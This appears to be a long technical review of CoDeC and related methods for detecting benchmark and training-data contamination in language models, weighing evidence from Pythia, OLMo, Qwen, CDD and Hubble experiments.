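Two of the five values are negative, so the score is 40%. The average Δ is +0.11, so context helped on balance, but the score depends only on the sign of each change. This makes scores comparable between models whose probabilities vary on different scales. It also means that an effect can be consistent enough to give a score near 100% without being large. If Δ is normally distributed with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the score is 98%, although context lowers the typical token's probability by only about 2%.

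The score's standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 texts and at most 5 with 100. CoDeC is therefore precise enough for small benchmarks, but a precise score may still not measure contamination.

Zawalski and colleagues illustrate the effect with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Pythia did not train on one of their texts, a GSM8K problem about the number of students in a class. Most of its tokens became more probable when another GSM8K problem, about tickets for a ball game, came before it. Nearly all the tokens in an ArXiv abstract from the Pile, about trapping ultracold atoms, became less probable when an abstract about a trapped ion came before it, even though both are about physics and use similar vocabulary.

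CoDeC is closely related to ReCaLL, but it subtracts the two averages instead of dividing them. Both averages are negative, so Δ is below zero exactly when the ReCaLL ratio is above 1. ReCaLL uses its ratio to rank single texts, while CoDeC takes the prefix from the suspect dataset and counts how many of the dataset's texts have a Δ below zero. This count could reveal an effect too weak to classify single texts, so CoDeC could still work even though ReCaLL failed in CheckMIABench.

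### The seen and unseen datasets

The 13 models come from six families trained on three corpora. Pythia, GPT-Neo and RWKV-4 trained on the Pile, OLMo on Dolma, and NVIDIA's Nemotron v2 and Nemotron-H on Nemotron-CC. The architectures also vary, since RWKV-4 is a recurrent network and the Nemotron models combine two designs.

| Corpus | Seen datasets |
|---|---|
| The Pile (10) | Hacker News, Wikipedia, GitHub, ArXiv, DM Mathematics, Pile-CC, PubMed Central, a sample of the whole Pile, Wikipedia articles about music, licence comments from GitHub |
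| Dolma (8) | C4, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Reddit, code, and three sections of Common Crawl |
| Nemotron-CC (10) | Wikipedia, StackExchange, ArXiv, and seven samples of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024 |

These sets overlap in content, so there are fewer kinds of seen text than datasets. The music articles are part of Wikipedia, the licence comments are part of GitHub, and seven of the ten Nemotron-CC sets are web pages from the same archive.

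For the unseen data, the team relied on publication dates and on files that had never been public:

| Unseen data | Reason for assuming it was unseen | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks: 14 for the Pile models, 7 for OLMo, 1 for Nemotron-H | published after the training corpus | some questions are older than the benchmark |
| Three Project Gutenberg books | added to the library after April 2025 | the books are old, so other sites may have had copies |
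| A global news collection and a collection of Amazon reviews | published after the training corpus | single articles or reviews may be older |
| An article with updates on the war in Ukraine | recent web page | none obvious |
| A project description, a meeting transcript, a Slack log and a Linux system log | the team's own files | unlike most of the seen text |

The benchmark MATH 500 is an example of the first problem, since its questions come from older school competitions. The Amazon collection dates from 2023 but includes reviews going back to 1996. If the team also used this collection for the Nemotron models, it is older than part of those models' corpus, which includes web pages from 2024. Such errors would put seen text among the negatives and make CoDeC look worse than it is.

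Distribution shift works in the other direction and is more serious. The team selected most of the unseen datasets by date, so a rule based only on publication date would separate them from the seen ones almost perfectly. The seen sets are also mostly broad samples of web pages, articles and code, while more than half of the unseen sets for the Pile models are benchmarks, each with a single template for all its items. Another item from the same benchmark will help the model with the template, whatever it trained on.

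The team took its Pile samples from MIMIR, which also contains held-out text from the same subsets that would have been a closer control. Comparing seen ArXiv papers with held-out ones would have kept date and format the same, and later researchers ran that comparison.

### Results for 13 models

The team also ranked the same datasets by loss, Min-K% and the zlib ratio. In this table, each AUC compares whole datasets, not single texts:

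| Model | Corpus | CoDeC | Loss | Min-K% | zlib ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | the Pile | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.923 |
| Pythia 1.4B | the Pile | 1.000 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.915 |
| Pythia 12B | the Pile | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.823 | 0.923 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | the Pile | 1.000 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.908 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | the Pile | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.835 | 0.927 |
| RWKV-4 430M | the Pile | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.923 |
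| RWKV-4 3B | the Pile | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.796 | 0.919 |
| RWKV-4 14B | the Pile | 0.996 | 0.773 | 0.815 | 0.927 |
| OLMo 1B | Dolma | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.719 | 0.805 |
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 1.000 | 0.656 | 0.727 | 0.781 |
| Nemotron v2 9B | Nemotron-CC | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Nemotron-CC | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.880 |
| Nemotron-H 56B | Nemotron-CC | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.867 | 0.920 |
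| All models | | 0.999 | 0.757 | 0.785 | 0.896 |

The AUCs are less precise than they look. Zawalski and colleagues list 24 unseen datasets for the Pile models, but the AUCs for these models are all multiples of 1/260 after rounding, which suggests that they compared 10 seen datasets with 26 unseen ones. They may have counted different parts of one benchmark separately. Each misordered pair then lowers the AUC by about 0.004, so the 0.996 for RWKV-4 14B means that one unseen dataset scored higher than one seen dataset. If CoDeC had ranked one seen dataset below all 26 unseen ones, the AUC would have fallen to 0.9. The OLMo figures fit 8 seen and 16 unseen datasets, so one misordered pair would lower the AUC by about 0.008.

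The 13 rows are not independent tests either. Eight of the models trained on the Pile, and the team tested them on the same datasets. If a benchmark scores low because its questions all look alike, it will score low for all eight. Their agreement shows that the ranking does not depend on the architecture, but it adds little evidence about why the datasets rank as they do. The rows amount to three experiments, one per corpus, which share some of their unseen files.

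If ten of the 36 datasets had been labeled "seen" at random and the rest "unseen", the chance of a perfect ranking would be about one in 254 million. Something systematic therefore separates the two groups, and training is one of several possible explanations.

The zlib ratio's results make the other candidates hard to dismiss. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, its AUC was only 0.515 for MIMIR's matched texts from the whole Pile, but here it reaches 0.923. Averaging over 1,000 texts magnifies weak signals, but differences between kinds of text are far larger than the effect of training, as Fu and colleagues found with code and web pages. The zlib ratio therefore almost certainly scores well here because the two groups contain different kinds of text. On Nemotron v2, even Min-K% nearly matches CoDeC.

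This doesn't prove that CoDeC works the same way. CoDeC uses each text as its own baseline, which removes the differences in difficulty that affect loss. But the effect of context also depends on the kind of text, and the team did not report a text-only baseline for that.

### Scores for individual datasets

Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous. In their experiments, nearly all the seen datasets scored above 80% and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%, most of them below 20%. On their project page, they use a wider ambiguous band of 40 to 80%, so a score of 50% counts as no evidence by the first standard but as ambiguous by the second.

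The scores of the Pile-trained models on individual benchmarks vary a good deal. This is a selection for two sizes of Pythia, neither of which should have trained on any of these benchmarks:

| Unseen benchmark | Content | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, test set | arithmetic word problems | 0% | 6% |
| BBQ | questions that test for social bias | 0% | 4% |
| IFEval | instructions with formatting rules | 2% | 2% |
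| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 3% | 3% |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | 16% | 28% |
| BFCL v3 | calls to software functions | 24% | 15% |
| LiveCodeBench v1 | programming problems | 7% | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 28% | 25% |
| RewardBench v2 | prompts for testing reward models | 36% | 32% |

Amazon reviews, the Gutenberg book *Colonial Memories* and global news had the highest unseen scores, up to about 60%. The team says a dataset may score high because its text is closely related to the training data. *Colonial Memories* is related to the many books in the Pile, and news and reviews are common on the web. The team says a dataset may also score high because it is so varied that one item does not help to predict another.

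Both reasons are plausible. These three datasets are also the ones most like the seen sets, because they are ordinary prose without a template. The gap shrinks as an unseen dataset becomes more similar in kind to the training data. It is 80 points or more for benchmarks like GSM8K, but closer to 20 for the highest-scoring prose. Held-out text from the Pile is even more similar, and the main experiment doesn't show whether any gap would remain there.

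The two Pythia columns also show how much scores can vary without contamination. Both models trained on the same corpus, but LiveCodeBench v1 scores 7% on one and 31% on the other. Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing several models, preferably of similar size, on the same benchmark and treating outliers as a warning. That advice is sensible, but an auditor should expect differences of 20 points or more between clean models.

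The gap can be much wider. The team scored more than 40 recent models on popular benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 8B had a CoDeC score of 62% on AIME 2025, compared with 3% for Pythia. Meta released the Llama model in July 2024 and the exam took place in February 2025, so the model cannot have trained on it. Under the team's advice, Llama would look like an outlier in the ambiguous band. The exam has only 30 problems, which gives a standard error of about 9 points, but that is far too small to explain a 59-point gap. Llama may have trained on many older problems from the same competition, in which case the score reflects familiarity with this kind of text.

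A separate experiment on annual mathematics competitions controls for format better, since problems from different years look much alike. It compared CoDeC scores for six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. The median score was 5 to 15 points lower for the later years, a statistically significant difference for every model. This supports the idea that training raises the score, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 60 points or more between typical seen and unseen datasets in the main experiment.

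### One benchmark, two splits and several model sizes

The study's best-controlled comparison, from the same survey of recent models, is between the GSM8K training and test sets for Qwen 2.5, a model family from Alibaba. According to Zawalski and colleagues, the Qwen 2.5 technical report states that the developers deliberately trained on the GSM8K training set and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of problem, and Pythia, which was trained on neither, serves as a control for differences in the text itself.

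| Model | GSM8K training set | GSM8K test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45% | 11% |

Pythia scores about the same on both splits, so the splits do not differ in a way that affects CoDeC scores. Every Qwen model scores much higher on the split that its developers say they used in training. Date, topic and format cannot explain that gap, so it is better evidence than the AUC of 0.999 that CoDeC responds to training. However, it comes from one benchmark, and nobody outside Alibaba can check what the models trained on or how often the training data repeated the problems.

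In the same rows, only the smallest Qwen model passes the 80% threshold. The 72-billion-parameter model scores 45%, which the paper's rule would classify as no evidence of contamination, even though its developers say they included the data in training. Comparing this score with the test-set score would still reveal the difference, but most benchmarks lack a second split that the developers are known to have left out.

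Zawalski and colleagues noticed that larger models tend to score lower. In their most striking example, a Llama-based family adapted by NVIDIA, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 76% on RewardBench v1 and 66% on AIME 2024, while the 253-billion-parameter version scored 22% or less on every benchmark. They acknowledge that the two models differ in their training data but think this alone cannot explain the gap. They suggest that large models rely more on general knowledge and less on memorization, as an experienced mathematician solves an equation without recalling an earlier example.

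This explanation is a conjecture, and it fits badly with the earlier evidence from MIMIR and from Hayes and colleagues that training text can be easier to detect in larger models. A large model may retain more of its training data and also make better use of an extra example. The second effect would lower its CoDeC score even if it remembered the dataset well, so a low score from a very large model is weak evidence that its training data was clean. Larger models do not always score lower, though, as the LiveCodeBench results for Pythia show.

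### Diversity, repetition and formatting

CoDeC assumes that the texts in a dataset have something in common. To see what happens when they don't, the team mixed four unseen sources: IFEval, GSM8K, the Linux system log and the meeting transcript. Each scored below 20% separately, but the mixture scored 41% on Pythia 1.4B, 55% on the smallest RWKV-4, 37% on OLMo 1B and 57% on Qwen3 1.7B. If the four sources were the same size, about three in four contexts came from a different source than the text being tested. Such contexts do little to help the model predict the text, as when a system log line precedes an arithmetic problem.

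In another experiment, the team either drew the context at random, as CoDeC normally does, or picked the most similar text available. They also placed text from one dataset in front of text from another. The unseen dataset was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects.

| Text tested | Source of the context | Random context | Most similar context |
|---|---|---|---|
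| the Pile (seen) | the Pile | 83.7% | 52.8% |
| MMLU (unseen) | MMLU | 37.2% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (unseen) | MATH 500 | 38.5% | 23.7% |
| MMLU (unseen) | the Pile | 84.7% | 44.5% |

The team emphasizes that similar context lowers both scores and leaves the gap between seen and unseen data mostly unchanged. The last row matters as much, because it shows that irrelevant context alone can push unseen data over the 80% threshold. Unseen MMLU questions scored 84.7% when preceded by random Pile text, slightly more than Pile text preceded by other Pile text. Two random documents from the Pile, such as a court opinion and a piece of code, are often just as unrelated, so a collection this mixed can score high even if the model has no memory of it.

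Diversity probably does not explain all the high scores. The music articles and the licence comments are narrow collections, chosen to test this point, and the team reports that training datasets score close to 100% whatever their properties. The team also measured diversity directly, by calculating how much the texts' numerical representations vary within a dataset. Diversity correlated with the scores, but not strongly enough to account for the pattern. However, the experiment included no music articles or licence comments from outside the models' training data for comparison.

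Repetition has the opposite effect. When a dataset consists of one text copied 100 times, the context always contains the text the model has to predict, and the score is 0% whether or not the model trained on it. Random sequences of words also scored 0%, presumably because seeing one random sequence helps the model predict another. Ordinary duplication matters much less. Reducing a sample of Wikipedia to eight texts, repeated 16 times each, barely changed the score.

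Formatting can hide contamination. Suppose a model trained on benchmark questions copied from a web forum, and an auditor tests it with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" added to each item. The model then learns the labels from the context, its confidence rises, and the contamination score falls. Zawalski and colleagues found that adding labels and changing spacing lowered scores even for known training data, but cutting texts short made little difference. They recommend testing only the part that would have appeared in training, usually the question.

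Which part of a dataset is tested can matter as much as the labels. On MATH 500, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had a CoDeC score of 71% on the problems and 12% on the solutions. The model may have trained on the problems alone, or on solutions worded differently from the official ones. Training on reworded solutions might inflate benchmark accuracy while training on the problems alone might not, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

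### Familiarity and membership

Zawalski and colleagues offer four explanations for why context should lower a model's confidence on training data:

- The model already knows the dataset's style, structure and vocabulary, so another example has little to add.
- The context contains patterns that the model has memorized, and these interfere with its memory of the text being tested.
- An example in the prompt acts like a small amount of extra training, which helps less when the model has already learned most of what the dataset can teach.
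- Training leaves the model at a narrow low point of the loss for memorized text, where almost any disturbance makes predictions worse.

The first and third explain why the benefit of context should shrink towards zero, but only the second and fourth explain why it should become negative, which is what the score counts. To support the link to extra training, the team compared the effect of context with that of fine-tuning and found similar curves. Their explanation that memorized patterns interfere with each other is less well tested. The MMLU results suggest a simpler possible explanation for some datasets, which is that irrelevant text before a passage worsens the model's predictions whether or not the model has memorized anything.

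The explanations also differ in what they imply about contamination. A model can learn the style of GSM8K from many imitations without training on any GSM8K questions. The first and third explanations predict a high score in that case too. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training corpus. On their project page, they write that "CoDeC measures familiarity" and that a model may recognize a question format without having seen the answers.

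They regard this as an advantage. They count training on similar data as contamination, because rephrased or synthetic questions can also inflate a benchmark score. This broad definition is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether a benchmark still tests anything new. It is much less useful for checking a company's statement that it kept a test set out of its training data, or for finding out whether a model trained on a particular book. If news articles score 60% because a model has trained on a lot of other news, the score doesn't show whether it trained on those articles.

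Evidence is mixed on how far the score reflects membership. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model scored 99% on the GSM8K training set and 24% on the test set, so familiarity with the style of the problems alone did not produce a high score. But fine-tuning Pythia on some MMLU questions also gave high scores on MMLU questions the model had not seen. The result may depend on how intensively a model trained on the dataset and how varied the rest of its data was, and an auditor of a closed model would know neither.

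The team also suggests that, of two models with equal benchmark accuracy, the one with the lower CoDeC score should generalize better. They do not test this by measuring such models on new tasks.

### Failure on GPT-OSS 20B

GPT-OSS 20B, a model with public weights from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset Zawalski and colleagues tried. Its confidence fell even when the context was an exact copy of the text that followed. They attribute this to heavy training for chat and reasoning. On plain text, the model keeps assigning probability to ending the passage and starting a dialogue or a chain of reasoning, and a longer passage makes this worse.

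It is the only complete failure they report, but milder versions would be harder to spot, since most recent models go through similar post-training. The team writes that base models and their chat versions typically get very similar scores, but its results include large exceptions. On LiveCodeBench v1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18% and its chat version 53%, while Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 35% and its chat version 0%. Llama's score might have risen because its chat training included programming problems, but it is hard to see how further training would remove contamination from Gemma.

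One of the team's artificial datasets, a single text repeated many times, could serve as a quick check before an audit. Pythia 1.4B, the smallest RWKV-4, OLMo 1B and Qwen3 1.7B all scored 0% on it, as they should. If a model scores well above zero there, auditors cannot interpret its scores on real benchmarks.

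## How scores change across training checkpoints and after deliberate contamination

CoDeC's AUC of 0.999 came from comparing different datasets on finished models. Researchers can also keep the dataset fixed and vary the training, by following one run across checkpoints or adding chosen texts to the training data, so that differences between datasets cannot explain a change in the score. The change can still reflect the model's familiarity with that kind of text, and OLMo's early checkpoints suggest that much of the CoDeC score comes from such familiarity.

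### CoDeC during OLMo's training

Zawalski and colleagues computed CoDeC scores for OLMo 7B from the untrained model up to step 477,000. For OLMo, their seen datasets are parts of Dolma, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and code, and their unseen ones are mostly newer benchmarks, books, news and private files.

| Training step | Share of the run | Seen datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 50% | about 50% |
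| 1,000 | 0.2% | near 0%, except code at 33% | near 0% |
| 10,000 | 2% | close to their final values | close to their final values |
| 10,000 to 477,000 | 2% to 100% | largely stable | largely stable |

An untrained model cannot use context, so adding an extra text shifts its predictions at random and lowers its confidence about half the time, giving a score of about 50%. Within 500 steps, OLMo had learned to use context, and nearly all scores fell towards zero, including those for text from its own training corpus. Scores for seen and unseen datasets separated between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when those for seen datasets rose sharply.

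The code subset probably scored 33% because OLMo, after 0.2% of its training, had not yet learned to use one code file to predict another, and the score was still falling from 50%. Zawalski and colleagues argue instead that memorization is the only possible explanation, since general language skills don't help with code. But a model this early in training has had little chance to memorize anything.

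### High scores for text not yet used in training

At step 10,000, OLMo had processed about 2% of its training data. Zawalski and colleagues drew 1,000 random texts from each dataset and don't mention limiting the sample to texts the model had already trained on. Without that limit, the model would have trained on only about 20 of the 1,000 texts by then. Yet the scores for the seen datasets were already close to their final values, which are above 80% in nearly every case.

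Zawalski and colleagues do not discuss this, but simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. CoDeC compares each text with five contexts from the same dataset, and the chance that OLMo had trained on none of these six texts by step 10,000 is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. If a subset scored 80%, and every comparison involving at least one text from earlier batches counted towards the score, those comparisons would supply at most 11 of the 80 points. The other 69 would have to come from comparisons in which the model had trained on none of the six texts.

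OLMo had probably learned what a Wikipedia article or a Reddit post looks like, so another example had little to add. Zawalski and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the model had seen enough to "recognize and memorize the distributions of its training sets". Some of the later texts may have shared passages with earlier ones, since web pages quote and copy each other, but that could hardly account for 69 points across Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers.

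The CoDeC paper also concludes that the method could warn developers about benchmark leaks very early in training, but the checkpoint results don't support this. Wikipedia and Common Crawl appear in OLMo's training from the first batches, whereas a leaked benchmark might be a few hundred questions scattered over the whole run. At step 10,000, the model would have trained on about 2% of those questions, so a high score would mostly reflect other text similar to the benchmark.

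Because OLMo's data order is public, a researcher could test directly whether CoDeC measures training on particular Wikipedia articles or only familiarity with Wikipedia. The test would compare, at a single checkpoint, the CoDeC score for articles from the first 10,000 steps with the score for articles scheduled for later. Equal scores would mean that CoDeC was measuring familiarity with Wikipedia, while any gap would be the effect of training on the earlier articles.

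### Why passage-level scores follow a different curve

Duan and colleagues had earlier tested passage-level detectors throughout the training of the deduplicated Pythia models, with very different results. They used checkpoints at step 1,000, at every 5,000 steps up to 95,000, and at step 99,000. At each checkpoint, they compared the same 1,000 unseen texts from the Pile's test split with a new set of 1,000 texts the model had seen in the previous 100 steps.

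The reference detector's AUC started near 0.5, rose quickly over the next few thousand steps, and then gradually declined. The other detectors followed similar curves. But on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, AUC stayed near chance throughout, and Duan and colleagues could not explain why.

They suggest that a model predicts all text badly at the start of training, so seen and unseen texts look alike. Soon afterwards it overfits because it has trained on little data for its size, and with more data it generalizes better. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it during a run, so the latest 100 steps affect a late checkpoint less than an early one. The AUC could therefore fall even if overfitting did not decrease.

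The curves for CoDeC and the passage-level detectors differ mainly because the researchers compared different things. In a made-up example, a model early in training has an average loss of 3.50 on Wikipedia articles it has just trained on and 3.53 on held-out ones. Later the two losses are 2.50 and 2.51. The model has become much more familiar with Wikipedia, and its loss has fallen by about 1.0 on both groups. This shared drop doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the gap between the groups, and that gap has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.01.

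CoDeC's validation compares the score for Wikipedia with scores for benchmarks and private files, not held-out Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't subtract the improvement shared by seen and held-out articles. The model's familiarity with Wikipedia develops early and lasts, as does the high score. The two experiments also used different models and corpora, but this is unlikely to explain why one curve declines while the other stays flat.

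Even Duan and colleagues' curve probably overstates how well the detectors work on most training text, since they found that using recently seen texts noticeably raised the AUC. They also drew different seen texts for each checkpoint. They noted that inserting one fixed set at various points in several training runs would be better, but ruled this out as too expensive.

### Fine-tuning on a chosen dataset

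Researchers can control what a model trains on by fine-tuning it, which takes less compute than pretraining. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and Qwen3 on ten datasets, one at a time. Five came from the Pile, and the others were GSM8K, Amazon reviews, global news, updates on the war in Ukraine and the book *Colonial Memories*. The CoDeC score rose above 90% in every case.

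For the unseen datasets, this is much better evidence than the AUC of 0.999. GSM8K has the same template before and after fine-tuning, so the template cannot explain why its score rises from nearly 0% to over 90%. Training on a dataset therefore raises its CoDeC score, but this doesn't show that the score identifies the texts used in training.

When the team fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on some MMLU questions, the score also became high for MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. They then tested how far the effect spread:

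| Text tested after fine-tuning on MMLU | Effect on the CoDeC score |
|---|---|
| MMLU questions used in fine-tuning | high |
| MMLU questions left out | high |
| Random excerpts, down to a quarter of each question | high |
| Other question-and-answer sets, such as GPQA | slightly raised |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | no transfer |

When they reversed the experiment, fine-tuning on other text and testing on the original MMLU, they found almost the same pattern. Fine-tuning on fragments or altered versions of the questions was enough to raise the score. The alterations included changing letter case, adding random tags and inserting random letters. They also had a GPT model rephrase texts from MMLU, GSM8K, Wikipedia and ArXiv, and found clear contamination whether they trained on the originals and tested on the rephrased versions or the other way round.

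CoDeC's high scores on reworded questions may have the same cause as its high scores on questions left out of the fine-tuning. Testing whether CoDeC connects a reworded question with its original would require comparing rewordings of questions the model had trained on with rewordings of questions it had not. If both scored equally high, the score would reflect only the style of the benchmark. If CoDeC does make the connection, that would be an advantage over the loss and reference detectors in MIMIR, which flagged paraphrased training text less often than text the model had never seen.

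Fine-tuning on a single dataset is also an extreme form of contamination. To get closer to ordinary training, the team mixed MMLU, GSM8K or GPQA into text from several parts of the Pile, and mixed eight unseen datasets together in another run. CoDeC scores rose for the added datasets in both experiments. The team did not track questions left out of these mixtures, so the results don't show whether familiarity extends to held-out questions as easily when a benchmark is only part of the training data.

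Some evidence from larger training runs suggests that the effect of contamination spreads less to other data. In Zawalski and colleagues' survey, the Qwen 2.5 models and several others have a wide gap between their scores on the GSM8K training and test sets. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B scored 75% on the training set and 13% on the test set, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 56% and 3%. A possible reason is that a model fine-tuned only on MMLU predicts an MMLU question whatever the prompt, so an example in the prompt adds nothing. A model trained on a broad mixture still relies on the prompt to predict what kind of text comes next, so an example helps.

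To see what fine-tuning changes inside a model, the team also trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia on GSM8K for two passes, which raised its CoDeC score to 100%. They then examined how strongly each token's prediction depended on earlier tokens. Before fine-tuning, the predictions drew on many tokens, including some in the context. Afterwards, they depended heavily on a few tokens in the current question and hardly at all on the context. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three GSM8K problems, but it favors the idea that context stops being useful over the idea that memorized texts disrupt one another.

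### Contamination that leaves no trace in sampled text

Fine-tuning can also show how much repetition a detector needs. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested a detector called CDD on Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. CDD needs only the text that a model writes, and it looks for a lack of variety:

1. Give the model a benchmark question and record its most likely answer, choosing the most probable token at every step.
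2. Generate 50 more answers with some randomness, and cut all answers to 100 tokens.
3. Count how many of the 50 differ from the first answer by at most 5% of the longest answer's length, which is five edits for answers of 100 tokens. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.
4. Flag the question as contaminated if the share of near-identical answers exceeds a threshold.

A model that has memorized an answer should keep producing it despite the randomness. To test this, Sela drew 500 GSM8K problems at random and divided them into 300 ordinary training problems, 100 contaminated ones and 100 clean ones. Each contaminated problem appeared 1, 5 or 10 times in the training data, which excluded the clean ones. Because the split was random, the contaminated and clean problems differed only by chance.

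Sela used full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The results for the 410-million-parameter model are accuracies, where 0.50 is chance. Training made three passes over the data, so the model trained on each copy of a contaminated problem three times.

| Fine-tuning method | Copies | Times trained on | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
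| LoRA, 0.2% of weights | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LoRA, 0.2% of weights | 5 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| LoRA, 0.2% of weights | 10 | 30 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, 6% of weights | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LoRA, 6% of weights | 5 | 15 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, 6% of weights | 10 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full | 5 | 15 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
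| Full | 10 | 30 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CDD detected contamination only after heavy repetition, and even then it failed with the smallest LoRA setting unless training continued for 20 passes. Perplexity and Min-K% detected it much earlier. Training can evidently raise the probability of a text long before the model starts to reproduce it, so varied answers are poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

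The lowest accuracies for perplexity and Min-K% could be due to chance. Sela used the threshold that gave each detector its highest accuracy. With 100 problems in each group, even random scores would then have an average accuracy of about 0.54, and would reach 0.58 or more about 8% of the time. HumanEval had only 32 problems in each group, so the average accuracy for random scores would be about 0.58 there. Sela counts anything above 0.55 as better than chance, which is too low a cutoff, but the accuracies of 0.75 and above on GSM8K are far too high to be due to chance.

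Scores such as perplexity and Min-K% performed close to chance when Duan and colleagues and Fu and colleagues tested them on Pythia's pretraining data, but they are often perfect in Sela's tests. The results differ because Sela's models made several passes over fewer than 1,500 items just before the test, while most documents in the Pile appear once or a few times among hundreds of billions of tokens. A detector that passes a fine-tuning test may therefore fail on pretraining data.

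### Random insertion during pretraining

Inserting texts at random during pretraining comes closer to the contamination that detectors are meant to find. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each model twice, once on the web text alone (the standard version) and once on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions added (the perturbed version).

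The team first removed 7,540 web documents that matched any of the texts to be inserted, so the number of copies would be accurate. They then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. Smaller datasets used only some of these counts. Each copy went into a gap between two documents, so the model processed it like any other document. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

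These are the AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The unseen texts are always those assigned zero copies.

| Copies | Book passages: loss | Book passages: Min-K%++ | Biographies: loss | Biographies: Min-K%++ | MMLU: loss | MMLU: Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
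| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

A single copy is barely detectable, which agrees with the MIMIR results. With sixteen copies of an MMLU question, the better detector reaches an AUC of 0.94, so passage-level detection can work for popular benchmark questions even though it fails on typical documents. However, exact copies are the easiest case, and questions on the web often appear with different wording or inside longer pages.

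Min-K%++ did slightly worse at 256 copies than at 64. Wei and colleagues were surprised that it fell short of a perfect AUC on heavily repeated text, since simpler scores such as the loss reached one. Min-K%++ divides by the spread of the model's log-probabilities, which approaches zero when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. This may make the score unstable on memorized text.

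In an ordinary corpus, the texts with many copies are licences, famous quotations and standard forms, which are often easy to predict anyway. A low loss on such a text could come from its simplicity or from its repetition, and searching the corpus cannot show which. Hubble chose at random which passages to insert 64 times and which to leave out, so apart from chance differences between the groups, a higher AUC at 64 copies must be an effect of the copies.

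Running the detector on the standard models provides a second check. These models were not trained on any of the inserted texts, so if a detector still separates the same two groups, it must be responding to something other than training. Wei and colleagues included two standard models in their detector tests.

The team inserted many kinds of text in the same run, and these could have affected one another, so they trained three smaller models, each with only one category of inserted text. Each memorized its category about as well as the model that received all the categories.

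In the paired comparisons, Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than its 1-billion-parameter one at the same number of copies. This is evidence against Zawalski and colleagues' suggestion that large models get lower CoDeC scores because they memorize less, at least up to 8 billion parameters. Memorization was weaker when the same copies were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Llama 3, like other commercial models, was trained on far more text (15 trillion tokens), so 16 copies might be much harder to detect in it than in Hubble.

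In six further runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the team inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training, an experiment similar to one that Duan and colleagues had considered too expensive. The finished models showed no measurable memorization of texts inserted only in the first quarter, but more memorization of texts inserted only in the last quarter than of the same texts spread over the whole run. A negative result on a finished model is therefore weak evidence that the model never trained on a text, especially if the text could have appeared early.

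### Does training on some questions affect the others?

Hubble also bears on the question raised by CoDeC's results on MMLU questions left out of fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmark questions they inserted into the training data and on others they left out. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting one copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions from PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. On the left-out questions, the perturbed models generally did no better than the standard ones, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. They did worse on left-out questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

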